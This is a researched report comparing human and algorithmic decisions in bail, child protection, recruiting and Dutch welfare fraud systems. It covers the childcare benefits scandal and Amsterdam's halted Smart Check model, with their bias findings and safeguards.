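Kentucky's judges make real decisions of this kind when they set bail. A defendant who can't pay money bail stays in jail until trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the risk score the state used from 2011 to 2013, which added up points for twelve questions. Judges saw the resulting risk category but not the number. A defendant who had recently moved to the area (2 points), had a history of drug use (2), had a previous misdemeanour conviction (2) and already had another case pending (7) scored 13, the top of the "moderate" range. A serious felony charge would add one more point and make the same person "high risk".

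In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise. In the months before, they had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared lower-risk cases, for which the law recommended a lenient decision, with high-risk cases, for which it recommended nothing. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points. But Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with the same score, so the racial gap grew. This was mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions when the recommendation was introduced.

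A racial gap in release without money bail can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, all at moderate risk, and releases 60% of each group without money bail. Another sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants, also at moderate risk, and releases 30% of each group. Overall, 54% of the white defendants and 36% of the Black defendants avoid money bail. Checking each judge's decisions separately would not reveal this gap.

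Albright's 2025 revision focuses on judges' incentives and no longer has a section on race. It also estimates a smaller effect for the recommendation itself, because the law made some judges look at risk levels they had ignored. Earlier work gives the racial finding some support. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that Kentucky judges accepted low scores more readily for white defendants. The rise in releases faded within a few years.

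If judges had followed the recommendation every time, they would have treated all low- and moderate-risk defendants alike. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that this would have raised these defendants' release rate from 63% to 100%. The rate actually rose to 67%. These figures count everyone the courts released, while Albright counted decisions not to set money bail. In this case, human discretion kept more people in jail and seems to have spread the benefits of the reform less equally. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar problem in Virginia, where judges who used a risk score gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.

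### Cases in which people did better than the software

Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported that the workers had reduced the racial disparity the score would have produced by itself. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated all their calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

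A newer study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there look for suitable people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job. They can work through the list or skip it, and can then search the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were contacted by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

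| | People without the software | Software alone (estimated) | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: Black–white gap in investigation rates | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Jobindex: women's contact rate relative to men's | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In both places, the software alone would have produced the largest disparity. But in Allegheny County the gap was already 7.8 points before the county adopted the tool, so the workers mostly stopped the tool from widening it.

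To estimate the effect of using software alone, the county assumed that every child the tool labelled high risk would be investigated. That would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children. They investigated fewer children overall, which tends to shrink a gap in percentage points, but the relative difference also fell. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% under the workers.

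It is less clear whether the workers chose the right families to investigate. The original analysis found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but the corrected analysis found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also point out that the workers' definition of a correct decision differs from the one used in the tool. A smaller gap in investigations is good for Black families if the investigations avoided were unnecessary, but not if they would have protected children.

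The Danish comparison has a different weakness. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The software's own lists were slightly more equal for the jobs where recruiters used them than for all jobs. Some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from the kinds of jobs involved.

Comparing recruiters with the software on the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, they achieved a ratio of 0.85 without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender. Automatically contacting the list's top candidates for those jobs would have given a ratio of 0.71. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers suggest that the software learned biases from a time when recruiters still saw names and photographs.

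However, the ratio compares all women and men in the database, rather than women and men equally qualified for each job. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, men would get more contacts even if recruiters were fair. But men were also overrepresented within most job categories, including childcare, so the mix of jobs can't explain the whole gap.

### A field experiment in child protection

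The best evidence about real decisions comes from a county in Colorado, where random assignment determined which families' cases came with a score. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children reported to the authorities between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and chose which families to investigate, usually about 30%.

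For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The model used the family's past contact with child protection, but did not use race or any information about the new allegation. Workers looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, and were free to ignore it.

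Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result alone could be chance, but a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by an amount that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. Teams with the tool investigated no more families than teams without it, but they chose better which ones to investigate, since the children they left alone later had fewer of these hospital visits than the children whom the other teams left alone.

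The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. With the tool, the rates were similar. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the true size of this change is uncertain. Gaps in children's health by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, though this could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported these changes in health gaps as highly significant because of a fault in how a statistical command handled the data.

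Grimon and Mills randomised access to the software, so their trial measures the effect of giving people a score and doesn't directly measure the effect of adding human supervision to software. The law requires some investigations whatever the score, so they didn't test the score alone. Instead, they simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Compared with teams using the software, this rule would have produced larger gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, sex and income. It would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

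The evidence from Allegheny County and Jobindex that people improved on the software relies on estimates of what the software would have done alone. These estimates are reasonable because researchers had the actual scores, but they can't account for how an organisation would have changed its rules if nobody had been there to correct them.

### What separates the good reviewers from the bad

The reviewers in these studies had different information. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had the same six facts about each applicant as the AI, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The Colorado teams could also read the new allegation, which the model's designers had deliberately left out. The score seems to have directed the teams' attention to information it didn't include. When they had the score, they mentioned siblings and custody 7% more often in their notes,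 and for families with a longer history they wrote more about what had recently changed. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases.

By this reasoning, a loan officer who only rereads the form, without asking the applicant anything new, is likely to repeat the model's mistakes or add others.

Extra knowledge isn't enough to make outcomes fairer, though. Kentucky's judges also had information about the alleged offence that the score did not include, and the racial gap still grew. Their incentives were different. As McKay explains, a judge's mistake becomes visible only when someone they released commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Albright argues that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature, and that they may have felt less protected from blame in more racially mixed places.

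Reviewers' preferences can also undermine software designed to be fair. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but not for those where people had strong preferences. Similarly, a bank that corrected its model's treatment of group B could lose part of the benefit if its officers still considered group B risky.

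Judges in Kentucky and social workers in Colorado both decide within minutes, so lack of time, a common explanation for poor oversight, can't explain the contrast between them. How they use that time may matter more. The Colorado score summarised years of records that someone would otherwise have had to search, so the team could give more attention to the current report. The teams also had to agree on a decision. Larger teams reduced some disparities more, although the researchers did not assign team size at random.

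At Jobindex, fairness increased as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. On jobs where recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio of women to men was 0.73 among candidates they only saw, 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. This fits the idea that attention makes people fairer, but nobody varied the amount of attention to test it. Better software might even make recruiters less attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because a higher-quality one let them "fall asleep at the wheel".

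The evidence on feedback is the weakest. The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for it, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that in a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants hardly changed their predictions about defendants in response to an algorithm, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was very accurate. That feedback was about the algorithm, whereas a loan officer needs to know how his own overrides turned out and whether they were equally good for both groups.

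A bank can't fully tell the officer how good his decisions are, because it sees only how approved loans turn out. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of applicants just beyond its cut-off. With the gains and losses assumed for the €10,000 loan, lending to people with a 12% risk would cost the bank €200 each on average, or about €20,000 for a hundred loans. If the applicants the officer chose to approve from beyond the cut-off repaid no more often than this random sample, his judgment would be adding nothing. If they repaid more often than the sample in group A but not in group B, he would be better at recognising good borrowers in group A. A hundred loans would reveal only a large difference, so the bank would have to continue the test for some time or pool the results of several officers.

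## Two Dutch welfare systems compared

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Ten years later, Amsterdam tried out a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The tax authority neglected accountability, transparency and human control, while Amsterdam worked hard to provide all three.

### The childcare benefits model

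The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income ones. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to pay some of it back.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on that investigation and a parliamentary inquiry to explain how the model worked. The tax authority built the model from past applications, both correct and incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. Applications with low scores went through automatically, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model also adjusted itself based on experience.

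One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. Two parents with otherwise identical applications could therefore get different scores if only one was a Dutch citizen. This makes it hard to accept the government's statement to Amnesty International that using citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor.

An official who reviewed a high-scoring application did not know why the score was high, but could label the parent a fraudster. Parents stopped receiving payments as soon as the model selected them, and officials then asked them for more evidence that they were entitled to the money. When parents asked what was wrong or missing, the tax authority refused to tell them.

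### The model, the rules and the officials

The tax authority could reclaim all the benefits a parent had received, and stop future ones, over a missing signature on her childcare contract or a late payment of her own share of the costs. If it had labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and no longer let her repay in instalments.

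Poorer families had to repay more because they had received more. If childcare cost €15,000, a missing signature could cost a family on the lowest income €14,400 and a family on a high income about €5,000. The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, which gave it a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusations were true.

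These rules would have ruined families even if the tax authority had chosen whom to check by lottery. The citizenship factor affected which families the authority chose. Removing it might have spread the harm more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but families would still have owed just as much for a missing signature.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, so at least 97% of them came under suspicion only because of their nationality. Officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Giving such officials more control over the model would not necessarily have protected foreign parents.

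It is hard to tell how much of the discrimination came from the model, because nobody knows whom these officials would have chosen without it. The model may also have learned from their past checks. If officials had checked foreign parents more closely, they would have found more mistakes by those parents, and the model would have treated them as a higher risk.

### Who answered for it

In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018. Parliament set up its inquiry in July 2020, the same month the data protection authority reported on the use of nationality. The inquiry concluded in December that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the model came into use.

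The data protection authority called the tax authority's use of data on dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The Dutch technology site Computable reported that the tax authority should have deleted that data in January 2014. The fine was addressed to the finance minister, so it was paid with public money.

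The tax authority received a further fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people it suspected of fraud (AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). It had no legal basis for the list, and much of the information on it was wrong, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation, but many others were still waiting. The cabinet had resigned in January but was still governing as a caretaker. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no redress for discrimination.

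### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, caseworkers read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city hoped that software would select fewer people and find more real mistakes. *Trouw*'s *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

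The city chose an "explainable boosting machine". It learns how much each fact, such as a given amount of savings, should add to or subtract from the score, then adds them up. Staff can therefore see what raised a particular score, which is much harder with the bank's 500 trees. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts, none of which was gender or nationality. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

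According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one official checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and a third official made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the software had not flagged. The city trained them to use the model and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

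The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. "Everyone was against it," one member told the reporters. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data to find fraud was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory.

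The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project, according to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. Welfare recipients could therefore influence the model's design but not prevent its use. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

### Finding and correcting a bias

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

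| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. This share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. But among people with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The gap looked smaller on the city's measure because, in this data, only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate and so could be wrongly flagged, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants.

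The model produced this gap without using nationality, so some of its 15 facts must have acted as proxies for it. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. When the city checked its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom were worth investigating. The engineers can count each of those 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, so that both sets count as 50 cases. If they make the opposite adjustment for Western applicants, the two groups look equally risky in training.

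The correction removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, a predictable result when the groups' base rates differ. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they did even worse after the correction. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

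### The pilot

The corrected model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model, in tests | Corrected model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the software led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. The cut-off for flagging applications was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags,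 but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to assess because, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the model replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

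The evidence on bias can fairly be called inconclusive if the numbers were small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the software wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is about 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the software treated men and women alike.

### Why the city stopped

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm.

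The city had decided to continue only if it was certain that the model didn't discriminate, so any doubt was a reason to stop. In the childcare scandal, doubt was held against the parents, who had to prove that they were entitled to their benefits.

Amsterdam could stop its system because it had counted errors by group, had run a limited trial, and had a politician who expected to be held accountable for the result. The readable model seems to have mattered less. Staff could see why an application had received its score, but the reversal of the bias showed only in the totals. Those totals depended on officials' judgments about which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective.

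Stopping the model did not make the selection of applicants fair. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had shown the same bias against women and Dutch nationals that the model showed in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own.

Applicants' complaints are unlikely to reveal such a pattern. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council, reports that the welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but that only four complaints since 2020 had "discrimination" in their description. The letter also announces a trial of random checks alongside the checks staff start when something looks suspicious. If random checks found mistakes equally often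 among women and men, but staff sent twice as many women to investigators, a higher rate of mistakes among women could not explain the difference. The city also promised a report on bias in the human process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Public information about the model is also outdated. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it leaves out the pilot's results and still says that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do.

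### A success or a mistake?

Smart Check can be seen as a success for responsible AI because the city found a problem after 1,600 applications and stopped using it within months, at an estimated cost of €535,000. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, argues that progress requires trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it should never have used such a model on real people. He warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He is right about detection, because dividing 1,600 people by five yes-or-no traits gives 32 groups of 50 on average. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, that would be about five people in each group, too few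 to compare.

But this objection applies to caseworkers as well, as Berkers pointed out. The Participation Council's argument about proportionality is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on whether the model is biased. If 3% of the 1,600 applications are fraudulent, the city would have to profile every applicant to look for about 48 cases. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake there might mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

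Amsterdam had good reason to test the model, but less reason to let the test affect applicants. It had already tested the first version without consequences for anyone, and it could have tested the corrected version the same way on new applications. That would probably have revealed the same problems without exposing people to investigations that their representatives had opposed.

The wider dispute continues. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

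### What two cases can't settle

The two systems differed in much more than their safeguards. The tax authority dealt with hundreds of thousands of households and reclaimed money that families had already spent, while Amsterdam ran a small trial on new applications. Even a badly biased Smart Check would probably have done less damage. Amsterdam also introduced its safeguards together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

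The two cases are also not independent, because Amsterdam's officials had the childcare scandal in mind when they designed Smart Check. Many of the civil servants in the Dutch experiment on following an algorithm's advice had it in mind too. The Amsterdam officials' caution may have come from the scandal as much as from any safeguard, and a city without such a recent warning might have given the team its extra year.

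Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Journalists ran the test, found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and published the results in 2023. The city eventually suspended the system. So outsiders can get an unfair system stopped even when the organisation running it has never checked it for bias, but they need access to the evidence. Amsterdam released its code and documents immediately, whereas in other investigations Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material.
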